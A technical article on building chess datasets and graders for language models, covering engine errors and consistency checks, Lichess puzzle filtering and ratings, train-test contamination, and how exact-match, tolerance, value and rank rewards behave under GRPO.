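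Leela makes the same kind of mistake for a different reason. Its search concentrates on moves its network rates highly, so it may hardly examine a surprising sacrifice. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a puzzle in which White can force mate. After 60 million nodes, Leela had spent 92.5% of its search on a single capture and put White's chance of winning at 5.9%. In *Impartial Games* (2022), Leela missed a winning sequence after more than a million nodes in a position where a conventional search would typically find the mate almost instantly. Because the two engines have different blind spots, a large disagreement between them is a good reason to recheck a position.

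A fortress causes the opposite error. One side has extra material but cannot break through, so the game is a draw, but the engine counts the material and reports a winning advantage. The search may not correct this, because the stronger side can keep making harmless moves until the search reaches its depth limit.

Dietrich Kappe trained a Leela-style network on endgames and gave rough figures for its evaluations of drawn positions in the forum thread *Leela endgame training?*. They fell from about 2.5 pawns to about 0.2 after Kappe gave a tenth of the starting positions a random half-move count, so that the network trained on games closer to a fifty-move draw. If Stockfish gave such a position +250 centipawns today, its WDL model would rate it an almost certain win. Stockfish's error rate would be hard to measure, because few fortresses with more than seven pieces are in any tablebase. One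 warning sign is an advantage that stays level as the search deepens, since in a won position it usually grows.

### What the engine isn't told

Some errors come from the input. An engine that receives only a FEN may score a move as winning even though the move lets the opponent claim a draw by repetition. Stockfish's manual recommends sending the starting position and all the moves instead. python-chess' *UCI engine communication* describes a function that does this automatically.

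The fifty-move rule is easier to handle because a FEN includes the counter. But if someone preparing a dataset drops the counter or resets it to zero, the engine evaluates the position as if both sides had the full fifty moves left.

If a language model plays a whole game, the engine should receive the same move history as the model. If the model sees only an isolated position, the engine should receive only that position, because a label that depends on earlier moves would mark the model down for information missing from its input.

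Illegal positions are another hazard, because Stockfish requires correct input and may crash without it. Martin and colleagues found positions in the earlier team's random dataset that had both kings in check or impossible double checks. Stockfish crashed on some and returned ordinary-looking evaluations for others. These evaluations are more dangerous than the crashes because they are meaningless labels that are hard to notice. Checking every FEN with a chess library before the search starts prevents most crashes and meaningless labels.

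### Engines against perfect play

Tablebases allow an exact count of an engine's errors, but only in small endgames. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) tested Leela 0.27 on every legal three-piece and four-piece position in nine types of endgame, except positions where the choice of move makes no difference. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

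With a strong network and no search, Leela made about 47,600 mistakes in 20.6 million four-piece positions, or one in 434. Searching 400 nodes per move cut this to 714, about one in 29,000, and eliminated all mistakes in three-piece positions. King and pawn against king and pawn was the hardest of the four-piece endgames, with 423 of the remaining mistakes.

In a few positions, a small amount of search led to a worse move than no search. In one of them, Leela's network alone preferred the winning pawn move, but searches of up to 1,600 nodes chose a king move that only draws. Leela played the pawn move consistently only from about 2,700 nodes. In another position, Leela needed about 12,000 nodes to find a winning move.

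*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) extended the comparison to Stockfish 15.1, Leela 0.29 and some five-piece endgames. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, compared with 1.32% and 1.07% for Leela. Searching 400 nodes greatly reduced both engines' mistakes in the four endgames where the researchers tried it.

These percentages are weak evidence of how accurately Stockfish labels positions. The researchers set both engines to a rating of 2850, and Stockfish is much stronger than that unless an option weakens it. A limit of 400 nodes is also tiny for Stockfish, which searches that many in under a millisecond. A grader can look up every one of these positions, so the engine's errors matter most in positions that neither study could test.

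### Checking an engine against itself

When a position has too many pieces for tablebases, researchers can still test an engine by giving it two positions that must have the same value and checking whether its evaluations agree. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. If the evaluations disagree, at least one must be wrong, but the test doesn't show which one.

Martin and colleagues first reproduced the earlier team's results with Stockfish 15 at depth 10. The dataset mixed random positions, mate problems and endgames with real games. In about 10% of mirrored pairs, the evaluations differed by more than 100 centipawns and by more than half of their combined size. They then searched 21,000 positions from Lichess games to depth 20. When they flipped the board from left to right, disagreements almost vanished once the allowed gap exceeded 30 centipawns. Stockfish 16 did somewhat better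 than Stockfish 15.

The remaining disagreements can be large. At depth 20, Stockfish 15 put the better side ahead by 0.66 pawns in a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, but by 2.17 pawns in the mirror image of that position. At depths 19 and 21, the two evaluations agreed within the researchers' tolerance.

Stockfish can evaluate a position and its mirror image differently, partly because of the order in which it lists the legal moves. Flipping the board changes this order, which changes what the search prunes. Martin and colleagues found that forcing the orders to match at depth 10 removed 95% of the differences for random positions and 64% for Lichess positions, but at depth 20 it removed only 10% and 5%. They call the behaviour a feature and not a bug, since no order is more correct than another. That is reasonable for Stockfish's developers, but the differences still add noise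 to the reward when the engine is used to train a model.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, ran similar tests on 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. Besides mirroring each position, they played the engine's recommended move and checked that the evaluation stayed about the same. They converted evaluations to a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, so a gap of 0.25 means a difference of 0.125 in expected score. The table gives the share of positions with gaps above each of two thresholds.

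| Engine and nodes per search | Mirror, over 0.05 | Mirror, over 0.25 | Best move, over 0.05 | Best move, over 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela 0.29, 400 | 0.4% | 0.01% | 19.5% | 0.2% |
| Stockfish 15.1, 81,000 | 25.0% | 4.7% | 25.6% | 5.1% |
| Stockfish 15.1 with its older hand-written evaluation, 81,000 | 25.8% | 4.5% | 23.2% | 4.4% |
| The same, with a much larger budget | 16.4% | 1.4% | 17.0% | 1.6% |

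The engines in the first two rows are about equally strong, because the researchers chose 81,000 nodes for Stockfish to match Leela in games. Stockfish still looks far less consistent, partly because its WDL conversion turns moderate advantages into near-certain wins, which exaggerates the gaps. The mirror test also favours Leela, whose network always receives the board from the viewpoint of the player to move, so swapping the colours barely changes its input.

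More search made both engines more consistent. Raising Leela's budget from 400 to 3,200 nodes cut the share of best-move gaps above 0.05 from 19.5% to 6.5%. With Stockfish's hand-written evaluation, the larger budget (the paper gives its size as both 1.4 million and 4.1 million nodes) made mirror gaps above 0.25 about two thirds less common. Fluri and colleagues take this as slight evidence that the amount of search matters more for consistency than a well-trained evaluation.

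The Stockfish result at 81,000 nodes is a warning for anyone labelling at 100,000, because it suggests that roughly one position in twenty has an expected score that is unstable by more than 0.125. This figure doesn't measure how often the engine picks the wrong best move, because an error that raises every move's evaluation equally cancels out when a grader compares the moves.

Newer releases are stronger. At a minute per game plus 0.6 seconds per move, Stockfish 14 needs about sixteen times as long as Stockfish 17 to play equally well. A recent release is therefore the better labeller for the same computing time, but this comparison doesn't measure how often that release misjudges a position, and the consistency results above don't cover releases after Stockfish 16.

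### Auditing the labels

A dataset's builder can measure its stability directly. The first step is to draw a random sample, say 2,000 positions, and label it again with the same engine version and ten times the nodes, clearing the memory before each search. With 30 moves per position and a million nodes per move, this takes about 13 core-hours, or 2% of the core-hours used for the original labels.

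The main figure to report is how often the best move changes. If it changes in 200 of the 2,000 positions, the rate is 10%, with a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points. Many of these changes will be swaps between nearly equal moves, which do little harm, so the audit should also report how much expected score the original best move loses according to the deeper search. A dataset where the best move changes in 10% of positions with an average loss of 0.005 is much better than one where it changes in 3% with an average loss of 0.3. Reporting both figures separately for openings, middlegames and endgames shows where a larger search budget would help.

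A second check tests the engine on positions with seven or fewer pieces, using endgame tablebases. revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* announced that Lichess offers these tables free to download or query online. The engine must run without tablebase access, or it will read the answers from the same tables. The result to report is how often the move it chooses gives away a win or a draw.

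Puzzles with known solutions can serve as a third check. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) calibrated Stockfish 17 on 1,000 of them by running it at several depth and time limits and counting how often it chose the solution's first move.

Agreement with a deeper search doesn't prove that a label is right. In the endgame where Leela needed about 12,000 nodes to find a winning move, a 4,000-node audit of a 400-node label would also have missed the move and confirmed the wrong label.

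## Choosing positions that have one right answer

An engine's small errors matter less in a position where one move is far better than all the others. If the best move wins a rook and the next best loses one, an error of 30 centipawns in either evaluation won't change their order. Grading is also simple, because the grader can compare the model's answer with a single stored move. Chess players call these positions puzzles, and Lichess offers more than six million of them for free.

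### From a game to a puzzle

Lichess-puzzler, the free program that generates Lichess puzzles, takes its positions from games that people have played. According to a user in a forum thread started by SimpleChess1337, it reads the site's public archive, which holds only rated games. The program looks for a blunder, a move that shifts the evaluation sharply in the opponent's favour, and takes the opponent's best reply as the candidate solution. Stockfish then searches the position again. *New Puzzles are here!*, Lichess' announcement of the current system, gives the limit as 40 million nodes per position, which takes one processor core about half a minute.

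In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (Feng, Veeriah and colleagues, 2025), the generator tests whether a solution is unique by first looking for a forced checkmate within 15 moves. If there is one, no other move may also lead to mate. If there isn't, the generator converts the evaluations of the best and second-best moves into winning chances and requires a gap of 0.7 between them. The conversion uses the Lichess Win% curve, stretched to run from −1 to 1, so a gap of 0.7 equals 35 points of Win%. *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models* (Selkee, Rissanen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same conversion.

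If the position passes, the program plays the best move and the opponent's best reply, then repeats the test on the solver's next turn. It never tests whether the opponent's reply is unique. The stored solution ends when the solver no longer has exactly one good move.

Feng and colleagues tried several gaps on about 44,000 Lichess puzzles and 30,000 other positions, and used 0.5 in their version. The table gives the highest evaluation the second-best move can have without the position failing the test.

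| Best move | Second-best, gap of 0.7 | Second-best, gap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −471 | −298 |
| +200 | −197 | −81 |
| +400 | −40 | +69 |
| +600 | +56 | +169 |
| +900 | +127 | +250 |

At the Lichess setting, a move that saves a draw passes only if every alternative scores below −471 centipawns. If the second-best move keeps an advantage of more than 168 centipawns, no centipawn score for the best move is high enough to pass.

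These limits depend on the engine version. The generator used Stockfish 12 to 15, whose centipawns were worth less than today's. Scores of +400 and −40 from Stockfish 15 would be roughly +300 and −30 now, and the gap between them would shrink from 0.70 to 0.56. Using a current engine with the old threshold therefore makes the filter stricter.

### One position through the filter

Puzzle 00008 comes from a game in which Black captured a rook on g3 with the bishop and overlooked White's reply. After the capture, the position is:

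`r6k/pp2r2p/4Rp1Q/3p4/8/1N1P2b1/PqP3PP/7K w - - 0 25`

White's rook takes the rook on e7 (`e6e7`) and threatens checkmate on h7. Lichess tags the puzzle as "crushing", its label for evaluations of at least +600. At +600 White's winning chances are 0.80, so the filter requires every other move to score below about +56. The obvious alternative is recapturing the bishop with `h2g3`. Black then takes the rook on e6, leaving White with a queen and knight against a queen and two rooks. If the engine scores that at −600, White's winning chances are −0.80 and the gap is 1.60, more than twice what the filter requires.

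The generator next plays Black's reply, a queen check on b1. White has three legal moves. Blocking with the rook allows mate on the next move, and blocking with the queen trades queens and leaves material roughly level. Blocking with the knight (`b3c1`) wins, because after Black's queen takes the knight, White's queen recaptures from h6, leaving White with a queen and rook against a rook and bishop. Several moves should win from there, so the solution stops after three moves by White.

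When Feng and colleagues applied their test to a million Lichess puzzles, 95.25% passed, and Selkee and colleagues found 95.05% with a similar test. Some of the remaining 5% are sound puzzles that failed because the engine version and details of the test differ from the original. Others have a second solution. A contributor to the forum thread *i think puzzle uutff should be removed* recalls a puzzle with two winning moves, both leading to mate in 39, which the generator accepted because it hadn't searched deeply enough to see that the second move won. Lichess removed the puzzle.

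### The Lichess puzzle database

The counts in Lichess' *Puzzle Themes* add up to 6,350,668 puzzles. Each row of the downloadable file contains a puzzle's identifier, FEN, moves in UCI notation, rating with its uncertainty, popularity score from users' votes, number of attempts, themes, link to the source game and, for some puzzles, opening. Themes include motifs such as "fork", the phase of the game, the solution's length and the goal. An older version of the page, Lichess' *Puzzle themes*, lists about 3.9 million, and the two versions can be compared by goal.

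| Goal | Older count | Current count | Current share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality (up to 200 centipawns) | about 43,000 | 43,030 | 0.7% |
| Advantage (200 to 600) | 1,170,319 | 1,893,252 | 29.8% |
| Crushing (600 or more) | 1,688,436 | 2,440,265 | 38.4% |
| Checkmate | 988,451 | 1,974,121 | 31.1% |

Checkmate puzzles have risen from 25% to 31% of the database, while the number of equality puzzles has hardly changed. Random samples from downloads made at different times are therefore not directly comparable.

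Each puzzle's FEN shows the position before the opponent's blunder, and the first listed move is the blunder itself. A test should therefore apply that move, show the model the resulting position and use the second move as the correct answer. A common mistake is to give the model the FEN as listed. In puzzle 00008, for example, the FEN has Black to move, and the first listed move is the losing capture `f2g3`. The programmer who started the forum thread *Am I missing something in the puzzles database* took this move for the solution and concluded that the file contained the wrong moves. A grader that made the same mistake would reward the blunder.

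Checkmates need a special rule. According to the database's documentation, quoted in the thread, a mate in one may have several solutions, and "any move that checkmates should win the puzzle". Mate-in-one puzzles make up 14% of the database, but another user in the thread points out that the problem can also arise on the last move of a longer mating line, so the rule should cover all checkmate puzzles. A grader can handle every case by playing the model's move and using the chess library to check whether the result is checkmate.

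*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) and *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) both count a puzzle with several moves as solved only if every move matches the stored line. Under this rule, a model that finds each move 80% of the time, independently, solves 51% of three-move puzzles. Lesort and colleagues show the model each position separately, with the earlier moves already played correctly. This is safer than asking for the whole line at once, because a model that expects a different defence from the stored one could give a correct line that doesn't match. A contributor to *Puzzles* explains that when several defences are about equally good, the one in the file depends on the engine's version and settings.

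### What a puzzle's rating predicts

Lichess treats each attempt at a puzzle as a rated game between the solver and the puzzle, and a failed attempt counts as a win for the puzzle. It calculates ratings with Glicko-2, a system related to Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. A solver with the same rating as the puzzle should solve it about half the time. A puzzle's rating measures how hard it is for people who use the site, and changes as more of them try the puzzle. Puzzle 00008 was rated 1830 after 228 attempts. In *lichess puzzles*, a copy of the database on the hosting site Hugging Face, its rating is 1913 after 6,230 attempts. Puzzle 0008Q is rated 1419 in that copy and 1257 in another. A benchmark that groups puzzles by rating should store the ratings it used.

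Lesort and colleagues tested whether these ratings also predict difficulty for language models. They chose 1,118 puzzles rated from 400 to 2800 and mostly tested inexpensive models, many of them at low reasoning settings. Solve rates fell steadily as ratings rose. When they grouped the puzzles into 200-point bands, the correlation between rating and solve rate was −0.94 for puzzles of one or two moves and −0.996 for puzzles of three to five moves.

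Those correlations are less impressive than they look, because they come from only eight bands and four bands, and averaging within a band hides how much individual puzzles vary. Rating and length also can't be separated in this sample, since all the shorter puzzles are rated below 2000 and all the longer ones above it.

As puzzle ratings rise, the language models' solve rate also falls more slowly than a human player's would. In the standard Elo model, each 200-point increase multiplies the odds of success by 0.32. For the language models, the factor was 0.72 on shorter puzzles and 0.45 on longer ones. At a factor of 0.72, a model that solves half the puzzles rated 1000 would still solve 21% of those rated 1800, whereas a human who solves half the puzzles rated 1000 should solve about 1%. Combining models of very different strengths can alone produce a flatter curve, so the slope for any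 single model may be steeper. Ratings are good enough for sorting puzzles into easy and hard groups, but a model that solves half the puzzles rated 1500 doesn't have a playing strength of 1500.

### What the filter leaves out

Positions with one clearly best move are rare in ordinary chess. Feng and colleagues sampled a million positions from Lichess games, and only 4.32% passed their test, even with the looser threshold of 0.5. Choosing a move in the other 96% of positions is a large part of playing chess that a puzzle set doesn't test.

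The filter tends to select tactical positions, because a gap that large usually means that one move wins material or forces mate and the others don't. Only 4.1% of Lichess puzzles have the "quiet move" theme, which Lichess defines as a move that doesn't give check, capture or create an immediate threat to capture. The castling theme applies to 2,652 puzzles, or 0.04%, although most players castle in most games. A position where the best move slightly improves a badly placed knight almost never passes, since several other moves are usually nearly as good.

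Unlike a player in a game, someone solving a puzzle also knows that the position contains a win, or at least a move that avoids disaster, and can reject any line that merely keeps the game level. Lesort and colleagues give their models this hint in the prompt, which asks for "the single best move". A model trained only on puzzles might learn to look for a sacrifice in every position, including the many where none works.

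Their study contains some evidence that solving puzzles and playing well are partly separate skills. They used automatic methods to improve the puzzle-solving prompt, and the best result raised the accuracy of Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite from 26.3% to 33.9%. They then had the model play up to ten moves against Stockfish from ten starting positions. Its average loss per move fell from 56 to 53 centipawns, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The games were short and there were only 30 for each prompt, so the test could have missed a modest benefit.

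A builder can remove the hint by mixing puzzles with ordinary positions and giving every position the same prompt. The FENs in the Lichess file are convenient for this because each shows the board before the blunder, when the player to move often had several reasonable choices. Grading these positions requires engine scores for more than one move, because accepting only a single move would be unfair. There are also small collections of quieter positions. *Open sourced positional puzzles* contains 2,200 positions from Lichess games where the best move is positional. Its author selected them with three very strong players because such puzzles are much harder to find than tactical ones.

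### Keeping test positions out of the training data

Anyone can download the Lichess puzzles, so a language model's initial training data may include them and their solutions. Lesort and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out for their benchmark. A model that has memorised a puzzle can produce the move in the answer key without analysing the board, and the grader can't distinguish that from solving the puzzle.

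One sign of memorisation is a clear drop in the model's score on puzzles from games played after its training data ends, compared with older puzzles matched by rating, length and theme. This comparison uses the date of the game because Lichess may publish a puzzle years later. If the opponent found the winning reply during the game, the game record contains the solution, and a model trained on Lichess games may have seen it.

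Researchers who train their own models can choose which data to use for training and which for testing. Feng and colleagues put 99% of about 4.4 million puzzles into training and kept about 44,000 for testing. The split should at least keep all positions from the same puzzle together. Puzzle 00008, for example, produces three positions with White to move. If positions are shuffled individually, the second could end up in training and the first in the test. The training example would then show the white rook already on e7, which reveals the test answer.

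Splitting by source game is safer, and it is necessary when the training data includes complete games or other positions from them. The link in each row contains the game's identifier (`787zsVup` for puzzle 00008), and everything with the same identifier should go on the same side of the split. Builders should also remove positions that occur in more than one game, as many opening positions do. Two FENs can describe the same position with different move numbers, so the comparison should cover only the pieces, the side to move, castling rights and en passant. It should also detect the same position with colours reversed.

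Near-duplicates are harder to remove. Feng and colleagues measure the distance between two boards by the number of edits that turn one FEN into the other, which roughly equals the number of pieces that differ. In a sample of 40,000 Lichess puzzles, the closest match to each was about 12 edits away on average, and in the full database the closest matches will be nearer. A builder can use the same measure to find test positions that closely resemble a training position and report the score without them.

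Fresh positions avoid most of these problems, and the research institute Epoch AI generates its own puzzles for testing models. If 4.32% of ordinary positions pass the filter, finding 1,000 takes about 23,000 candidates. Searching 40 million nodes for each candidate would take roughly 200 core-hours in total and cost $8 at four cents per core-hour. Many of the 1,000 would probably be obvious recaptures, so starting from blunders, as Lichess does, is better.

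A new puzzle has no difficulty rating. According to *Predicting Chess Puzzle Difficulty with Transformers* (2024), a reliable rating takes hundreds of attempts by players of varied skill. The paper introduces GlickFormer, a neural network that estimates the rating from the puzzle itself. The alternative is to use recently published Lichess puzzles from games played after the tested model's training data ends. Lichess users make about three million puzzle attempts a day, and the site expected new ratings to settle within days.

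## Grading a move when several are equally good

Fewer than one in twenty positions from ordinary games have a single clearly best move. In the rest, a grader needs a rule for moves that are as good, or nearly as good, as the stored answer. The right rule depends on why the moves are tied. Some ties follow from the rules of chess, while others only mean that the engine's evaluation doesn't show which move is better.

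### Kinds of tie

A position may have several moves that give immediate checkmate. A user in the Lichess forum thread *puzzle failure* counted four such moves at the end of a puzzle, three by the queen and one by the rook, and Lichess accepted them all. Each ends the game with the same result, so storing only one of them in an answer key is arbitrary.

A fast win and a slow win also earn the same point. The length of a forced mate is a fact about the position, but the preference for a shorter one comes from the engine or the grader. Graders differ on how much speed should matter. In the thread *Accepted moves in training puzzles*, a user complains that Lichess may mark a mate in two as a bad move when there is a mate in one. *Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026) accepts any move that turns a mate in *N* into a mate in *N* − 1, which allows equally fast mates but not slower ones.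 *ChessPuzzle.net Version 3* (Bennedik, 2023) describes a puzzle site that now accepts slower mates too, unless a move "significantly delays the win", because the fastest mate is not always the easiest to find. Speed can change the result only when the fifty-move count is close to running out, since a slow win may then become a draw.

A game's earlier moves, which the solver may not see, can make one of two seemingly equal moves worse. The thread *Puzzle doesn't accept solution for a rare reason* describes a mate that Lichess rejected even though it was as fast as the accepted one. According to one user, the move would have repeated a position from the source game for the third time, which would allow a draw. A FEN does not include earlier positions, so the grader should accept both moves when a model receives only a FEN.

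Two moves can also be equal because they lead to the same position in a different order. If White can check and then capture, or capture and then check, and Black's replies are forced, both lines may end in the same position, which makes the two first moves exactly equal. They may not be equal if Black has a choice of replies in between. After `d2d4 g8f6 c2c4 e7e6`, for example, White may plan to develop knights to c3 and f3. Playing `b1c3` first lets Black pin that knight with a bishop on b4. After `g1f3`, the same bishop move is a check, and White can choose how to answer it. Two moves with the same idea may also differ in strength. A user in *Puzzles with more than one good solution* describes puzzles where two knight moves uncover an attack on the queen but Lichess accepts only one, and warns that there may be a clever reply to the other.

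In a drawn endgame, a tablebase may list a dozen moves that are all proven to keep the draw. An engine may still score one of them higher because its network evaluates the resulting position as more promising. Playing that move may help against an opponent who makes mistakes, but the game is still a draw with best play.

Finally, when the difference between two moves is smaller than the engine's noise, the engine's ordering is little evidence of which, if either, is better. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) collected 1,000 positions where at least five moves came within 3% of the best move's expected win rate. Their language model, QUEEN, reads the board through a network from the Leela project, yet it chose a different move from Leela's in 538 of these positions, and in 391 of those its choice was among the top five moves. An answer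 key built from Leela's choices would therefore have rejected many good answers.

### One puzzle under different rules

In the thread *error in new puzzle (played only 50 times)*, a user disputes a puzzle that accepts only a mate in one. An engine scored two other moves at +3.6 and +3.4 pawns at depth 37, and the user thought every winning move should count. Another user replied that the instructions say "find the best move", and a third said they had just lost a game after being five pawns ahead. The Lichess filter can let such a puzzle through because it requires a gap in winning chances only when there is no forced mate.

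The answer key has some basis in the rules of chess, since the mate is a proven win and the other two evaluations are estimates. But if the other two moves also win, they earn the same point. The table shows how several grading rules would treat all three moves and a hypothetical fourth-best move evaluated at 0.00. It assumes 30 legal moves and treats the evaluations as current Stockfish centipawns.

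| Grading rule | Mate | +3.6 | +3.4 | 0.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tolerance of 0.05, Lichess curve | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tolerance of 0.05, Stockfish curve | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Top three moves | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Value, Lichess curve | 0.999 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Value, Stockfish curve | 1 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | 0.50 |
| Value, exponential in centipawns lost | 1 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
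| Rank | 1 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

The two tolerance rules disagree because they use different players' winning chances. People on Lichess score about 79% from +3.6, so missing the mate lowers their expected score by 21 percentage points. Stockfish would almost always win from there. Only the mate should count when testing whether a model can find mates, but all three winning moves should count when training a strong model to keep a won game.

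*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) counts a move as a "top move" if its win rate is among the three highest. This rule can give a sensible result when several moves are equally good, but it ignores how many good moves there are. If only one move wins, the rule also accepts two mistakes, and if five moves are equally good, it rejects two of them. Another measure in the paper subtracts the average win rate of all legal moves from that of the chosen move, then divides by the average. In a position where every move draws, a perfect answer scores zero.

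*The Weight of Silence* (2026) uses the exponential rule as its reward. A legal move that loses *c* centipawns earns $e^{-c/120}$, a correct checkmate earns 1, and an illegal move earns −1. A loss of 50 centipawns earns 0.66, and a loss of 200 earns 0.19. But the engine scores a forced mate at about 1,500 centipawns, so a move that wins without mating counts as a loss of over 1,100 and earns almost nothing. This makes the value reward effectively the same as exact match in the disputed puzzle.

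### A group of eight answers

Suppose a model answers an ordinary position eight times. It plays the move in the answer key twice, an equally good move three times, and a blunder three times. The engine gives both good moves an expected score of 0.95 and the blunder 0.30.

Under exact match, two of the eight rewards are 1 and six are 0, so the mean $\mu$ is 0.25. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the standard deviation of such 0-or-1 rewards as $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, which is 0.433 here. Under value grading, the mean is 0.706 and the standard deviation is 0.315.

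| Move | Answers | Exact-match reward | GRPO advantage | Value reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyed | 2 | 1 | +1.73 | 0.95 | +0.77 |
| Equally good | 3 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.95 | +0.77 |
| Blunder | 3 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.30 | −1.29 |

Exact match penalises the good alternative as heavily as the blunder, whereas value grading makes both good moves more likely. Tolerance grading gives the good moves 1 and the blunder 0, which produces the same advantages as value grading. This is because GRPO removes the scale of the rewards, so any two reward values give advantages of +0.77 for the five samples with the higher reward and −1.29 for the three with the lower.

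Exact match does even worse when no answer in the group gives the move in the answer key. If five answers give moves that are just as good and three give blunders, all eight get a reward of 0 and the model learns nothing from them. Under either of the other rules, it would still learn to avoid the blunders.

If the moves really are equally good, a model that learns to always play the one in the answer key is no weaker in that position. The main drawback is that training is wasted on arbitrary choices. In a test, requiring an exact match also understates the model's strength by counting good moves as failures.

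### When exact match is good enough

Exact match is simple, needs no engine during training and gives the same grade every time. It is also hard to game, because a model earns reward only by playing the stored move, whereas value grading can reward any move that the engine overrates.

Exact match and tolerance grading agree on Lichess puzzles that have no forced mate. Lichess requires the keyed move to beat every other move by 35 points of Win%, so any tolerance below 35 points accepts only the keyed move. The two methods can disagree on mating puzzles, where another move can also mate at once or win without mating.

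Lesort and colleagues scored five models on puzzles of three to five moves by exact match and by regret, the difference between the engine's evaluations of its best move and the model's move. Median regret and exact match ranked the models in the same order with both the original and optimised prompts. The researchers preferred medians because missing a mate or giving an illegal move could produce a regret of 200,000 centipawns, more than 200 times the value of a queen. After prompt optimisation, one model's mean regret fell from about 49,400 to 40,300, while its median barely changed, from 830 to 834.

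This agreement is reassuring for puzzles but is weak evidence that the two measures would agree on ordinary positions. The comparison covered only five models, and Lichess had already removed most positions where the measures could disagree. When the same researchers had models play games, they used regret, because most positions in a game have no single reference move.

### Small differences that GRPO magnifies

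Value grading becomes unreliable once a model stops blundering. Suppose four of eight answers score 0.951 and the other four score 0.949. Dividing each score's difference from the mean by the standard deviation of 0.001 gives advantages of +1 and −1, although a slightly longer search could easily reverse the order. Value grading then works much like exact match, with engine noise determining which move counts as correct. If the labels are stored, the same error recurs each time the model trains on the position, so repetition doesn't average it out.

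*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticised this division for a related reason. When rewards are 0 or 1, the division gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never solves. The paper's variant, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. In the example, the advantages shrink to +0.001 and −0.001, compared with +0.24 and −0.41 for the group with three blunders.

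A proof and an experiment both support leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards when rewards are noisy. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the random error in GRPO's updates, and the bound quadruples when the standard deviation halves. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested the change on open-ended writing tasks, with another model supplying finely graded, noisy rewards. Leaving out the division raised the trained model's win rate on one benchmark from 48.7% to 52.6%. It made little difference on mathematics problems with rewards of 0 and 1.

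Under exact-match grading, Dr. GRPO still gives the good alternative and the blunder the same advantage, now −0.25. It also gives rare successes less weight than GRPO does. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), GRPO weights an improvement at success rate *p* by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. That is about 10 when the model succeeds 1% of the time and 2 when it succeeds half the time, while Dr. GRPO weights both equally. GRPO's extra weight on rare successes is useful when a program can prove that the answer is correct, as with a difficult checkmate, but risky when the reward is an engine's estimate.

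A compromise is to add a constant to the standard deviation before dividing. With a constant of 0.02, the advantages in the noisy group fall to about ±0.05, while the advantages in the group with blunders stay at +0.73 and −1.21.

Tolerance grading removes the noise by giving all eight answers the same reward. But if the reward also includes a small bonus for short answers, that bonus determines every advantage. *EFRame* (2025) warns that this can penalise a correct answer merely for being long, so its experiments use binary rewards wherever possible.

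Rank rewards also give different scores to equally good moves. Zhang and colleagues rank moves by expected score and break ties deterministically. If five of 30 legal moves tie for best, they receive rewards of 1.00, 0.97, 0.93, 0.90 and 0.86. In a GRPO group of five answers that each play a different one of these moves, the advantages range from +1.41 to −1.41. Larger ties are common in won positions, because Stockfish reports winning chances in thousandths and rounds many of them to 1,000. If 20 of the 30 moves tie, the last of them gets only 0.34. Giving every tied move the average of their ranks removes these differences in reward, but the grader must also treat moves as tied when their scores differ by less than the noise.

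### Setting a tolerance

The tolerance has to be wider than the engine's noise. To measure that noise, a dataset's builder can reuse the relabelled sample from the audit and record how much relabelling changed the gap between the best move and each close alternative. If 95% of the gaps change by less than 0.01 in expected score, a tolerance of 0.03 leaves a reasonable margin. A much wider tolerance starts to accept real mistakes, since even a model that loses only 0.03 on every move loses half a point in 17 moves.

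The band should be in expected score because the same centipawn loss matters more in some positions than in others. *Zugwise* (2026), a study of handwritten scoresheets, calls a move "sound" if it loses less than 50 centipawns, which is reasonable for describing human games. But on Stockfish's September 2026 curve, a 50-centipawn drop lowers the expected score by 0.04 when the evaluation starts at 0, by 0.21 at +100 and by less than 0.001 at +300. A reward with this band would accept a serious mistake at +100 and might reject a harmless move at +300.

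Bhaskar and colleagues use a wide band, counting a move as a mistake only if it lowers the expected win rate by 10% or more. QUEEN avoided mistakes in 97.1% of 1,000 positions from human games and 91.6% of 1,000 puzzles. The first figure leaves little room to show that another model is better. A narrower band would separate strong models more clearly, as long as it is wider than the noise.

Tang also accepts a move if it improves the engine's evaluation of the position. That works for forced mates, where the number of moves to mate should fall by one. Elsewhere it is a poor test, because even a perfect move can only preserve the position's true value, so any improvement comes from an error in the engine's evaluation before or after the move.

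If the goal is checkmate, the grader should accept every move that mates immediately. For longer mates, it can accept any move that keeps a forced mate within a chosen limit, such as two moves longer than the shortest one.

The last step is to drop positions where the set of accepted moves is unstable. Suppose the first search gives four moves expected scores of 0.62, 0.61, 0.585 and 0.40. With a tolerance of 0.03, the grader accepts the first two. A deeper search gives 0.62, 0.60, 0.595 and 0.41, so the third move now qualifies. The builder should remove this position or search it further. Reporting how many positions were unstable also helps, because the remaining positions are easier to grade than those in ordinary chess.

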